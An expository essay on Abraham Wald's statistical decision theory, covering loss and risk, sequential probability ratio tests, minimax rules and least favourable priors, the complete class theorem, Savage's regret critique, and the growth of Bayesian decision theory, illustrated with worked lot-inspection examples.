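# Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory and learning as loss minimization

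## Stating a statistical problem as a decision

Statistical decision theory treats the analysis of data as a choice among actions whose consequences depend on an unknown fact. A manufacturer who inspects a few items from a large lot must decide whether to ship the lot or scrap it, and a physician who runs a trial must decide whether to recommend the treatment. On this view, a method of analysis is good to the extent that it leads to small losses. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a mathematician who worked in Vienna and New York, gave the theory its general form between 1939 and 1950. Statisticians and economists still use most of his concepts, as do machine learning engineers, who train a program by reducing its average loss on a set of examples.

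Before Wald, statisticians had one theory for estimating and another for testing. Ronald Fisher developed a theory of how to estimate an unknown number, such as the mean of a population, from a sample. His method, maximum likelihood, chooses the value that gives the observed data the highest probability. In large samples, under fairly mild conditions, this estimate has the smallest variance among estimates whose errors approach a normal distribution. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked on testing hypotheses. A tester can reject a hypothesis that is true (a type I error) or fail to reject one that is false (a type II error). Neyman and Pearson proposed fixing the probability of a type I error, often at 5 percent, and then finding the test with the lowest probability of a type II error.

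Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, explained what Neyman and Pearson's theory added to older practice. For n measurements with normally distributed errors of unit variance, the classical test rejects the hypothesis that the true mean is zero when the sample mean lies more than 1.96/√n from zero. This happens 5 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true. But infinitely many other rules also reject a true hypothesis 5 percent of the time, and the classical theory gave no reason for preferring this one. Neyman and Pearson could give a reason, because they also compared how often each rule fails to reject a false hypothesis.

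Wald came to these problems from geometry. He was born in Kolozsvár, Hungary (now Cluj, Romania), and received his doctorate at Vienna in 1931 under Karl Menger. He could not get a university post there, so he earned a living by tutoring a banker in mathematics and then advising an institute for business-cycle research. He left for the United States in 1938, after the Nazi annexation of Austria, and settled at Columbia University. His 1939 paper, "Contributions to the Theory of Statistical Estimation and Testing Hypotheses", already contained nearly all the main concepts of statistical decision theory, though not always under their present names (Schneeweiss 2005, *Abraham Wald*). Jacob Wolfowitz, Wald's student and later his collaborator, thought it was probably Wald's most important single paper, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*.

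Wald extended the theory in lectures at Notre Dame in February 1941, which the university printed in 1942. His war work then led him to study experiments that can stop early, the subject of *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) and a 1947 book, *Sequential Analysis*. A 1947 paper and *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) generalized the decision theory, and a 1950 book, also titled *Statistical Decision Functions*, brought the results together. Wald died in a plane crash in India that December while on a lecture tour.

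### States, actions, loss and risk

To put a problem in Wald's form, the statistician first lists the states of nature, which are all the probability distributions F that could have produced the data. Fisher, Neyman and Pearson had worked with families of distributions fully specified by a few numbers, such as a mean and a variance, but Wald dropped this condition. In one of his 1942 examples, an investigator asks whether two quantities are independent and knows nothing else about them, so the states include every joint distribution the pair could have.

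The statistician then lists the available actions d and the possible observations x. A decision rule δ (Wald's "decision function") specifies in advance which action to take for every possible set of observations. In later versions of the theory, a rule may also assign probabilities to several actions and select one at random according to those probabilities.

The loss function W(F,d) gives the loss from taking action d when F is the true distribution. Wald called it the weight function because it expresses how much each error matters. In the 1942 lectures, it is zero for a correct decision and positive for a wrong one.

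Samples vary by chance, so the same rule can lead to a good action on one day and a bad one on the next although the state has not changed. The risk of a rule averages over this variation. In 1942 Wald defined it as the expected loss, with the expectation over all the samples that F could produce. By the 1950 book, as Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, reports, he had added the price of getting the data:

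r(F,δ) = expected value of W(F,δ(x)) + expected cost of the observations.

The risk is a function of F, so each rule has one risk for every state. Suppose, for example, that either 10 or 30 percent of the items in a lot are defective. Scrapping the better lot costs $100, shipping the worse one costs $300, and each inspection costs $1. An inspector checks five items and scraps the lot if any are defective. The inspector scraps the better lot with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410, so the risk in that state is 0.410 × 100 + 5, or about $46. The inspector ships the worse lot with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168, so the risk in that state is 0.168 × 300 + 5, or about $55.

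A more patient inspector scraps the lot only on finding two defectives among the five. The same arithmetic gives a risk of about $13 for the better lot and $163 for the worse. Waiting for a second defective lowers the risk for the better lot but raises it for the worse one, so the manufacturer cannot choose between the inspectors from the risks alone. The choice requires a further principle, such as Wald's minimax rule, which keeps the highest risk as low as possible, or a Bayes rule, which minimizes the average risk after weighting each state by its probability.

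Someone must also set the $100 and the $300 before the arithmetic can begin. Wald told his audience that the question of how to choose the loss function is "not a mathematical nor statistical one". The investigator has to decide how serious each error would be, which depends on the purpose of the investigation. In industrial production, that seriousness can often be expressed in money, but elsewhere this may be much harder. Two investigators who share the same data and assumptions can properly act differently because they have different things to lose. Fisher came to object to any use of losses in scientific inference. Wald's reply, in effect, is that a user who has settled the losses can expect a more satisfactory answer about which rule to use.

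### Testing and estimation as special cases

A test is a decision problem with two actions, accepting the hypothesis and rejecting it. In 1949 Wald discussed the simplest loss for this case, which is 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Leaving aside the cost of observation, the risk is then the probability of a type I error when the hypothesis is true and the probability of a type II error when it is false. If the loss is instead a for wrongly rejecting and b for wrongly accepting, these probabilities are multiplied by a and b respectively.

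Wald's theory thus contains Neyman and Pearson's, and in one situation leaves it almost unchanged. This happens when a single form of test has the lowest type II error rate against every alternative, whatever type I error rate the tester chooses. Wald pointed out that the loss function then affects only the choice of type I error rate. A tester who always uses 5 percent is therefore making an unstated judgement about losses.

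In point estimation, the action is a number. If θ is the true value and t the estimate, a common loss is the squared error, W(θ,t) = (t − θ)². The risk is then the mean squared error, which equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. For n normal measurements with unit variance, the sample mean has a risk of 1/n for every θ. Wald gives the efficiency of the sample median relative to the mean as 0.6366, so the median has a risk of about 1.57/n in large samples. Someone who accepts squared error as the loss and trusts that the errors are normal has no reason to use the median here. Interval estimation can also be stated as a decision. If the loss is 0 when the interval covers the true value and 1 when it does not, a 95 percent confidence interval has a risk of 0.05.

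Wald cared most about the problems that fit neither description. In one, a manufacturer must keep the quality of a product between two limits and wants to know from a sample whether it lies below, between or above them. Wald granted that the manufacturer could estimate the quality and see where the estimate falls, but by his standards this does not give the best answer. Squared error, which measures how close the estimate is, does not reflect which limit is worse to cross.

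His other main example starts from p quantities, each with an unknown mean and each measured n times. The usual test is of the hypothesis that all p means are zero. An investigator who rejects that hypothesis generally wants to know which means are not zero, and the test does not identify them. Each mean either is zero or is not, so there are 2^p possible answers, or 8 for three means and 1,024 for ten. In Wald's scheme this is a problem with 2^p actions, one for each way of sorting the means into zero and nonzero. It differs from a test, which has only two possible answers, and from an estimation problem, because the investigator does not need the values of the means. The investigator has to supply a loss for every combination of true grouping and chosen grouping. The loss might be a fixed amount for each misplaced mean, or it might be larger for overlooking a real effect than for reporting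 a false one. Choosing the degree of a polynomial to fit to data has the same structure, with one action for each degree.

### Deciding when to stop observing

In his 1950 book, Wald named two restrictions on statistical theory that had lasted until about ten years earlier. Statisticians had dealt only with testing and estimation, a limit that disappears once the list of actions can be anything. They had also assumed single-stage experiments, in which the investigator fixes the number of observations, collects them all, and then decides. Wald's 1942 lectures still assumed a fixed number of observations. In the 1950 theory, the rule also covers whether to continue observing after each stage, so the number of observations depends on earlier results. The cost of observation must therefore enter the risk as an expected value.

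The push towards many stages came from the Navy. Early in 1943 Captain Garret L. Schuyler complained to W. Allen Wallis, who directed research at Columbia's wartime Statistical Research Group, about the large samples that statisticians required for testing naval shells. Schuyler argued that an experienced officer would often see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that a new method was plainly better or worse, yet the firing had to go on to the end. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman guessed that a test that allowed stopping early could keep the same error rates and use fewer rounds on average. They doubted that they could work out the mathematics quickly enough, so they took the idea to Wald.

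Wallis recalled, in an account reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), that Wald was unenthusiastic at their meeting. Wald phoned the next day to say that the idea was logical but that he expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that sequential tests existed and were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), Walter Bartky in Chicago had worked on sampling in stages earlier and George Barnard in England was working on it at the time, but Wald was the first to solve the problem of sequential tests with any generality.

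His solution, the sequential probability ratio test, decides between two fully specified hypotheses, H₀ and H₁. After each observation the tester computes the ratio λ: the probability of all the data so far under H₁, divided by their probability under H₀. If λ has reached an upper limit A, the tester stops and accepts H₁. If it has fallen to a lower limit B, the tester stops and accepts H₀. Otherwise the tester takes another observation. Schneeweiss gives Wald's approximate limits for a probability α of wrongly rejecting H₀ and a probability β of wrongly rejecting H₁:

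A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Every sequence of data that ends with λ at or above the upper limit A is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Together, these sequences have probability 1 − β under H₁ and α under H₀, so 1 − β is at least A times α. The two sides are equal if λ lands exactly on the limit, and nearly equal if it overshoots only a little. The lower limit follows in the same way.

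In the earlier example, the lot is either 10 or 30 percent defective, and H₀ is the hypothesis that it is 10 percent defective. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the limits are A = 0.90/0.05 = 18 and B = 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. A defective item is three times as probable at the 30 percent rate, so each one multiplies λ by 3. Each sound item multiplies λ by 0.7/0.9, or 0.778. If the first three items are defective, λ rises to 27, which is above A, and the inspector scraps the lot. If the first nine are sound, λ falls to 0.104, which is below B, and the inspector ships the lot. If one defective turns up early, shipping takes fourteen sound items instead of nine.

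A fixed-sample test needs 33 items to keep within the same two error rates, and it scraps the lot if seven or more are defective. The sequential test needs an average of about 17 items if the lot is the better one and about 15 if it is the worse. These averages ignore overshoot, so the true ones are slightly higher. At the prices given earlier, the sequential inspector's risk is roughly $22 for the better lot and $46 for the worse. Both figures are lower than those for the inspector who always checks 33 items ($37 and $61) and the inspector who checks five and scraps the lot if any are defective ($46 and $55).

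Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error probabilities needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether H₀ or H₁ is true. Its advantage over a fixed sample therefore doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. The theorem covers only the two specified states, so it gives no such guarantee for a lot with 20 percent defective, which lies between them. It also takes the error rates as given, so a user who starts from losses still has to work out which α and β justify the observations they require.

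The government kept the method secret until 1945. Thousands of wartime production facilities used it, apparently with great success, according to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*. After the war it spread less widely than its simplicity might suggest. Schneeweiss attributes this partly to the expense of drawing items one at a time, which is worthwhile mainly when inspection itself is expensive, as when testing a shell means firing it. The saving in observations is also modest when the share of defectives is neither very low nor very high. The method is now also used in clinical trials, for ethical reasons.

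## Choosing a rule when the true state is unknown

Risks alone do not determine whether an inspector should scrap a lot at the first defective item or wait for a second. Wald first discarded every rule for which some other rule had no higher risk in any state and a lower risk in at least one. He usually chose the minimax rule from those that remained, which is the rule whose largest possible risk is smallest. He found that this choice is closely connected mathematically to prior probabilities for the true state, although he doubted that people could supply them.

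A simpler version of the lot problem shows how this works. A lot is either good or bad. Accepting a bad lot costs 10, rejecting a good one costs 5, and a correct decision costs nothing. The inspector has one free test, which gives the right result 80 percent of the time in either state. The lot can pass or fail and the inspector can accept or reject it, so there are four rules that leave nothing to chance:

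| Rule | Risk if the lot is good | Risk if the lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
| Follow the test | 1 | 2 |
| Always reject | 5 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the test | 4 | 8 |

An inspector who follows the test rejects a good lot 20 percent of the time, for a risk of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and accepts a bad lot 20 percent of the time, for a risk of 0.2 × 10 = 2. Doing the opposite of the test is inadmissible, because following the test has a lower risk in both states. None of the other three rules has a lower risk than another in both states.

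In his 1942 lectures, Wald made admissibility the first principle for choosing a rule and thought there could scarcely be an argument against it. But many admissible rules usually remain. He found it very reasonable for someone who has a prior to average the risk over it, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct such a measure of belief. He therefore defined the "best" rule as the one whose highest risk is lowest. He conceded that any definition of "best" is somewhat arbitrary.

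### Minimax rules and least favourable priors

Of the four rules in the table, following the test has the lowest maximum risk, 2. The inspector can reduce this by randomizing. Suppose the inspector rolls a die, rejects the lot on a six regardless of the test result, and otherwise follows the test. The risk for a good lot is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5 = 5/3, and the risk for a bad lot is 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 0 = 5/3.

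No rule has a lower maximum risk. If the lot is bad with probability 2/3, the average risk is 5/3 for following the test or always rejecting, and 20/3 for each of the other two rules. Randomizing among these rules only averages their risks, so every rule has an average risk of at least 5/3. A rule's maximum risk cannot be lower than its average risk, so it is also at least 5/3. The die rule has a maximum risk of exactly 5/3, so it is minimax. It is also a Bayes rule for the prior that puts probability 2/3 on "bad".

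Statisticians call this prior least favourable because it maximizes the lowest attainable average risk. If the probability of a bad lot is π, the average risk is 10π for always accepting, 1 + π for following the test and 5(1 − π) for always rejecting. Always accepting is best when π is below 1/9, following the test is best between 1/9 and 2/3, and always rejecting is best above 2/3. As π increases, the lowest average risk rises from 0 at π = 0 to 10/9 at π = 1/9 and 5/3 at π = 2/3. It then falls to 0 at π = 1, where the lot is certain to be bad.

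An inspector who really believed that the probability was 2/3 would gain nothing by rolling the die, since following the test and always rejecting have the same average risk. Leonard Savage (1972), a statistician who had worked with Wald at the Statistical Research Group, made the general point in *The Foundations of Statistics*: the expected result of a mixture is an average, so it cannot be better than the best of its components. Randomizing lowers only the worst-case risk. According to Schneeweiss, Wald showed that it is unnecessary even for that purpose when there are finitely many states and actions and the observations vary continuously. An inspector who measures a continuous quantity can move the cut-off slightly instead of rolling a die.

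The die rule has the same risk in both states. Wald had proved that minimax rules have this property under certain conditions, and he valued it because the user then knows the exact risk. He compared constant risk to the confidence level of an interval, which does not depend on the true value. In finite problems, the risk of a minimax rule equals its maximum in every state to which some least favourable prior gives positive probability. It may be lower in other states.

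### The game against nature

The inspector's problem has the same mathematical form as the two-person zero-sum games that John von Neumann analysed in 1928, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the inspector chooses a rule, nature chooses the state, and the inspector loses an amount equal to the risk. If neither may randomize, the result depends on who must reveal a choice first. An inspector who goes first can limit the loss to 2 by following the test. If nature goes first, the inspector loses nothing, because the right action is then obvious.

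Von Neumann proved that this gap disappears in every finite game when both players can randomize. The inspector can hold the payment to at most 5/3 by rolling the die, and nature can keep it from falling below 5/3 by making the lot bad with probability 2/3. The least favourable prior is therefore nature's best strategy.

Wald knew von Neumann's work when he lived in Europe. He proposed the minimax rule in his 1939 paper, five years before von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. In 1945, as Giocoli recounts, Wald explicitly described a statistical problem as a game against nature.

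Wald was cautious about what the comparison justified. In the 1950 book he acknowledged that one can hardly say nature wishes to maximize the risk. But since the experimenter does not know nature's choice, he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if nature did. This argument is weak, because not knowing whether a lot is bad may be a reason to distrust every prior, but it does not make the least favourable prior a better description of the lots that arrive. Savage thought the comparison had caused serious misunderstandings, including the idea that minimax assumes a malevolent nature. He held that the two theories share their mathematics but deal with very different situations.

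### The complete class theorem

A graph of the risks shows why minimax rules and priors are connected. Each rule is a point, with its risk for a good lot on the horizontal axis and its risk for a bad lot on the vertical axis. Randomizing between two rules produces the points on the straight line between them. Together, the rules fill a four-sided figure, the risk set, with corners at (0,10), (1,2), (5,0) and (4,8). The admissible rules lie on the two edges nearest the origin, from (0,10) to (1,2) and from (1,2) to (5,0). Any other rule can be replaced by one that lowers one risk without raising the other.

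For a given prior, all points with the same average risk lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − π)/π, and lines closer to the origin have a lower average. As such a line moves outwards from the origin, it first touches the risk set at the Bayes rules for that prior, where it is called a supporting line. For priors between 1/9 and 2/3, the supporting line touches only the corner (1,2), which represents following the test. At 1/9 the slope is −8 and the line lies along the whole upper edge. At 2/3 the slope is −1/2 and the line lies along the lower edge, which includes the die rule at (5/3, 5/3).

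The complete class theorem states that every rule that is not Bayes for any prior is beaten by one that is. For two states and finitely many rules before randomizing, the theorem can be proved from the graph alone. If an admissible rule has risks (x₀, y₀), no other rule has lower risks in both states, so the region below and to the left of (x₀, y₀) contains no point of the risk set. The region and the risk set are both convex: each contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A straight line can always separate two convex sets in the plane that do not overlap, and here it must pass through (x₀, y₀). The line cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region, so it must slope downwards or be horizontal or vertical. It is therefore a supporting line for some prior, and the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

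A rule that is not Bayes for any prior must be inadmissible, since every admissible rule is Bayes. Among the rules whose risks are at least as low as this rule's in both states, some rule has the smallest sum of the two risks, because the risk set includes its edges. No rule can beat that one, because a rule that did would have a smaller sum. It is therefore admissible, and so Bayes, and it beats the original rule.

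A Bayes rule may be inadmissible if its prior gives some state zero probability, because the risk in that state then does not count toward the average risk the rule minimizes. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951, *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*) dealt with the smallest complete class when the numbers of distributions and decisions are finite.

In 1947 Wald stated the decision problem in general form and proved a complete class theorem for it. His theory still assumed that the set of states was compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and contains its limits. The set of all normal distributions with unit variance fails this condition, because the mean can be arbitrarily large. In 1949 Wald removed the condition for discrete data. For continuous data he required only that a countable list of states come arbitrarily close to every state. He also stopped requiring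 the loss to vary continuously with the state, so the theory covered tests with a loss of 0 or 1. Using new results on zero-sum games, he proved that a minimax rule exists under weak conditions.

When the set of states is not compact, a complete class may have to include limits of Bayes rules. The sample mean is such a limit in the earlier problem of estimating a normal mean from n measurements with unit variance, where its squared-error risk is 1/n. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the Bayes estimate is the sample mean multiplied by nv/(nv + 1), and its average risk is v/(nv + 1). With 100 measurements and v = 1, the multiplier is 100/101 and the average risk is 1/101. As v grows, the multiplier approaches 1 and the average risk approaches 1/n. No estimate can therefore have a maximum risk below 1/n, so the sample mean is minimax.

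The sample mean is not a Bayes rule for any prior. Under squared error, an unbiased estimate can be Bayes only if its average risk is zero, and the sample mean's average risk is 1/n. No other estimate of a single normal mean dominates it, so a class that contained only Bayes rules would not be complete. In *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, Hodges and Lehmann considered Wald's Bayes method completely satisfactory for finding a minimax estimate that is itself Bayes. They used a lower bound on the variance of estimates to study further minimax problems.

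Wald noted that users can often make the set of states compact by placing bounds on the mean. Limits of Bayes rules may therefore matter less in practice than in the theory.

### The price of caution

A rule that protects against the worst state can have higher risk than other rules in the remaining states. Suppose an inspector examines n items and finds X defective. The usual estimate of the defect rate p is X/n. Under squared-error loss, its risk is p(1 − p)/n, which is highest at p = 0.5.

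Now suppose the inspector pretends to have seen a extra defective items and a extra sound ones, where a need not be a whole number. The estimate becomes (X + a)/(n + 2a), and its risk, the variance plus the squared bias, is

[a² + (n − 4a²)p(1 − p)]/(n + 2a)².

When a = √n/2, the term containing p disappears, so the risk is the same for every defect rate. The estimate becomes (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), which is the Bayes estimate for a beta prior with both parameters equal to √n/2. No estimate has a lower average risk under this prior. Because this estimate's risk is constant, no other estimate can have a lower maximum risk, so it is minimax.

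With 100 items, the minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110, and its risk is 0.00207 for every p. The risk of X/n is 0.0025 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0009 at p = 0.1, where the minimax estimate from 100 items is no more accurate than X/n from about 44. The minimax estimate has lower risk than X/n only when p is between about 0.29 and 0.71, and few manufacturers would expect p to be in that range. With 10,000 items, the range shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.57, and the minimax estimate reduces risk by at most about 2 percent.

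This result depends heavily on the loss function. An error of 0.05 matters more to most users when the true rate p is 0.01 than when it is 0.5. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) shows that X/n itself becomes minimax if the squared error is divided by p(1 − p), which increases the penalty for errors when p is near 0 or 1. The inspector's dissatisfaction with (X + 5)/110 may therefore mean that squared error was the wrong loss.

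Randomizing would not help the inspector here. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, found explicit minimax estimates for several problems under squared error and showed that randomized estimates are unnecessary when the loss is convex. Under such a loss, averaging two estimates gives an expected loss no greater than choosing between them at random.

### Savage's objection and the use of regret

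Savage raised a more serious difficulty in a 1951 review of Wald's book. Suppose action a loses 10 in one state and 8 in another, while action b loses 12 in the first state and 0 in the second. Always choosing a limits the loss to 10. Suppose there is also a free test that identifies the state correctly 80 percent of the time. Someone who follows the test has a risk of 10.4 in the first state and 1.6 in the second. Compared with always choosing a, this raises the risk by 0.4 in the first state and lowers it by 6.4 in the second. But 10.4 is more than 10, so minimax on raw loss still requires a, whatever the result of the test, and would do so even if the test were wrong only once in a million times.

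Savage's example in the book was a ladder that might be defective. Buying a new one means a loss of 1 whether or not the old one is defective. Using the old one means a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. A person who minimizes the highest possible loss throws the old ladder away, no matter how strongly tests indicate that it is sound.

Savage proposed applying minimax to regret, the loss of an action minus the loss of the best action in the same state. In the numerical example, the best action loses 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. Action a therefore has regrets of 0 and 8, and action b has regrets of 2 and 0. Without a test, the minimax rule is to choose a with probability 0.2 and b with 0.8, which gives a maximum expected regret of 1.6. With the test, the user can always choose b when the result points to the second state, and choose b with probability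 3/8 when it points to the first. This lowers the maximum expected regret to 1, so the test changes what the user does and is worth paying for.

The two versions agree whenever the best action in each state has zero loss, as in the lot example. Wald regarded such problems as typical, and Savage had assumed that the regret version was Wald's idea. But in conversation, Wald described it as Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it.

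Regret also has a drawback, because an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. In the example without a test, suppose the user gains a third option that loses 9 in the first state and 100 in the second. The best loss in the first state is now 9, so the regrets of a become 1 and 8, and those of b become 3 and 0. The minimax choice is now to take a with probability 0.3, up from 0.2, even though the new option is never worth using.

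Minimax regret can also lead people to disregard useful evidence. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, gave an example in which Savage's objection applies to regret but not to raw loss. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, replied that regret is still less vulnerable. In some problems no experiment has any value to a user of minimax on raw loss, but an experiment can always be devised that a user of minimax regret would pay for. Sadler also pointed out that Bayesians decline to pay for some relevant experiments. In the lot example, an inspector who puts the probability of a bad lot at 5 percent accepts the lot whatever the test result, and so has no reason to buy the test. This inspector has judged the evidence too weak to change the decision, which is easier to defend than ignoring a nearly infallible test.

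Economists now use minimax regret to choose between treatments after a trial. In *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) describe a case in which the loss is the welfare people forgo under the worse treatment. If errors in both directions count equally, the minimax regret rule is to adopt whichever treatment has the higher average outcome in the trial, however small its lead. A conventional test at the 5 percent level requires much stronger evidence for a new treatment. Minimax regret gives the same threshold only if losses from wrongly adopting the new treatment count 102.4 times as much as losses from wrongly keeping the old one.

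### Minimax as a rule for groups

Savage did not think minimax was right for every individual decision, even when applied to regret. His example was an even-money bet that the usual kind of car engine would be obsolete by 1970. Betting and declining each have a maximum regret equal to the stake, so a person following minimax regret would decide by tossing a coin, even if they had a definite opinion about the states and no reason to discard it. Savage expected readers to see at once that betting against obsolescence was the sound choice.

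A group may have a reason to use a minimax rule. Savage imagined people who value the possible outcomes in the same way but disagree about the probabilities, like jurors who accept the same law but differ about the facts. Each member calculates how far they expect a proposed action to fall short of the one they think best. The group then chooses the action whose largest shortfall for any member is as small as possible. If that shortfall is small, nobody has to accept what looks to them like a serious mistake.

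In one of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55 percent of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55 percent voted against it. They must place a single bet on the result after seeing a random sample of 1,001 ballots. The minimax agreement is to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample. Each man thinks the probability that this leads to the wrong bet is only about 0.0008, so both can accept it. Because both are certain, the sample changes neither man's opinion, and afterward one of them will believe that an improbable accident has made them lose the prize.

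Savage considered this tendency to regret the agreement a serious objection, especially when the "group" is a scientific field whose members never agreed to anything. The rule is also undemocratic, since an opinion has the same influence whether one member holds it or fifty do. Members who expect the group to use the rule may also misstate their opinions to move the result in their favour.

Armstrong and colleagues connect the need for a binding agreement with the plans that researchers now register before a trial. Such a plan fixes the test, so neither the researcher nor a journal that has accepted the plan can easily change the rule after seeing the data. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a later defence of minimax that applies to a single person rather than a group. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed axioms for individual preferences that are consistent with minimax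 choice and weaker than the axioms from which Savage had derived a prior for every rational individual.

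## What a prior is for, and how Bayesian decision theory grew from Wald

Wald used priors throughout his work, although he doubted that a statistician could usually supply one. Giocoli recounts that in 1939 Wald listed objections to assuming a prior, then introduced a hypothetical one because it helped him prove theorems and calculate good rules. In his 1950 book, Wald wrote that the prior might be unknown or might not exist. That year he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that his theory used priors "merely as mathematical tools".

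If probability means frequency in a long series of trials, some unknown quantities have no prior. When a factory turns out bad lots 20 percent of the time, its inspector can use 0.2 as the prior probability that a lot is bad. But the mass of a particle doesn't vary from trial to trial, so a physicist measuring it has no such frequency to use as a prior.

### From average risk to the posterior

Suppose the inspector does have a prior, which gives each state s a probability π(s). If p(x|s) is the probability of observing x in state s, and observations cost nothing, the average risk of a rule δ is

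Σₛ π(s) Σₓ p(x|s) W(s,δ(x)).

By Bayes's theorem, π(s)p(x|s) = m(x)π(s|x). Here m(x) is the overall probability of observing x, and π(s|x) is the posterior, the probability of state s once the inspector has seen x. Substituting this and adding up over the states first gives

Σₓ m(x) [Σₛ π(s|x) W(s,δ(x))].

The bracket is the posterior expected loss of the action that the rule assigns to x. The action for one x doesn't affect the bracket for any other x, and m(x) doesn't depend on the rule, so the inspector minimizes the whole sum by minimizing each bracket separately.

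In the lot example, accepting a bad lot incurs a loss of 10 and rejecting a good one incurs a loss of 5. If q is the posterior probability that the lot is bad, the expected loss is 10q for accepting and 5(1 − q) for rejecting, so the inspector should reject whenever q exceeds 1/3.

With a prior of 0.2 and a test that is right 80 percent of the time, a failed test raises the probability of "bad" to 0.5, so the inspector rejects. A passed test lowers it to 0.06, so the inspector accepts. The inspector therefore follows the test, which the graph of risks also shows is the best rule for any prior between 1/9 and 2/3. With more data, calculating the posterior is much shorter than comparing every rule. Ten pass-or-fail tests can produce 1,024 different sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, but a Bayesian inspector only has to compare two expected losses for the sequence that occurred.

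Under squared error, the expected loss of an estimate is the variance of the posterior plus the squared distance between the estimate and the posterior mean. The Bayes estimate is therefore the posterior mean.

### Savage's attempt to complete the theory

Savage tried to remove Wald's difficulty by redefining probability. In 1949 the Econometric Society held two sessions on work related to Wald's, where Savage argued that the frequency definition put "insurmountable obstacles" in the way of a theory of statistical action. He preferred the view of Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, that a probability measures how confident a particular person is that something is true. But de Finetti's theory gave no reason to randomize, which statisticians do when they design experiments. Savage hoped to unite de Finetti's theory with Wald's.

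The first seven chapters of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derive such probabilities from choices. Someone who would rather win $100 if it rains tomorrow than win $100 if a certain team wins evidently thinks rain more probable. Savage's postulates require such choices to be consistent. One of them requires a person to rank all the available acts. He also relied on what he called the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would not prefer act f to act g either after learning that an event had happened or after learning that it had not, you should not prefer f now. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies the postulates chooses as if maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution over the states, which is that person's prior. Utility here is a numerical measure of how much the person values each outcome.

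*On rereading Savage* (2021) reports that Dennis Lindley, a statistician who worked with Savage, demanded that opponents say which axioms they reject. Experiments have shown that people often violate the axioms, but Savage's defenders reply that this is no objection to a standard of how people ought to choose. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) answered that the case for this standard relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted.

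In the second half of the book, Savage set out to show that personal probability could justify the methods statisticians already used. Wald's minimax rule played a large part in this. Minimax has some appeal for a person with vague opinions, who may not trust their own estimate that one act has a low expected loss, yet be sure that another cannot lose more than a small amount. Savage partly succeeded with point estimation, but he could find no place for interval estimation. Someone who must act on an unknown number has to settle on one value, and he thought knowing its accuracy could at most satisfy "idle curiosity".

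In 1961 Savage called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". In the preface to the 1972 edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, he admitted that the second half of the book takes up one standard method after another without finding the justification he had promised, and that he couldn't explain how the promise had survived so many revisions.

By then he no longer wanted to rescue those methods. He said he was fully converted by the likelihood principle, which follows from Bayes's theorem and says that data are evidence about the states only through how probable the data are in each state. For example, an inspector checks twelve items and finds that only the last is defective. If the inspector planned to check twelve, the probability of finding at most one defective in a lot with 30 percent defective is 0.085. If the inspector planned to stop at the first defective,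 the probability of checking at least twelve is 0.020. A conventional 5 percent test therefore rejects the 30 percent hypothesis under the second plan but not under the first, although the inspector saw the same items. Under either plan, the data are 0.19 times as probable at 30 percent defective as at 10 percent, so a Bayesian with the same prior reaches the same posterior.

Robert Schlaifer, a historian whom Harvard Business School had assigned to teach statistics, reached a similar position without having read Savage. He found that the textbooks did not help managers make decisions under uncertainty. Managers often have no relevant frequencies or proper sample, but they have experience that they can express as a prior. Howard Raiffa, who had come to Bayesian ideas through game theory and operations research, joined the school in 1957, and the two published *Applied Statistical Decision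 Theory* in 1961.

Raiffa taught the method with decision trees, which have branches for choices and for chance events and which the manager works through from the far end backwards. With a prior of 0.2 in the lot example, accepting without a test has an expected loss of 2 and rejecting has one of 4, so a manager who skips the test accepts. With the test, the expected loss is 2.5 after a fail, which has a probability of 0.32, and 0.59 after a pass, which has a probability of 0.68. The average is 1.2. The test therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.8, and the manager should pay up to that much for it. By the mid-1960s Schlaifer's course was compulsory for hundreds of Harvard students a year, and Giocoli suggests that business schools helped to bring Bayesian decision theory into economics.

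### Does the complete class theorem vindicate Bayesians?

Some Bayesians justify their approach by Wald's theorem instead of Savage's postulates. In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory*, Kasy (2026) finds Wald's argument more convincing, because admissibility is a very sensible requirement and one of the usual axioms about preferences is more debatable. On this view, all reasonable estimates are Bayes estimates or limits of them.

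The theorem gives critics a way to challenge people who claim to do without priors. If their rule is admissible, then under the theorem's conditions some prior would justify it, and a critic can work out that prior and ask whether it is absurd. But the theorem doesn't favour any prior over another. Always accepting the lot and always rejecting it are each Bayes for some prior, so both meet Wald's criterion, just as a rule that follows the evidence does.

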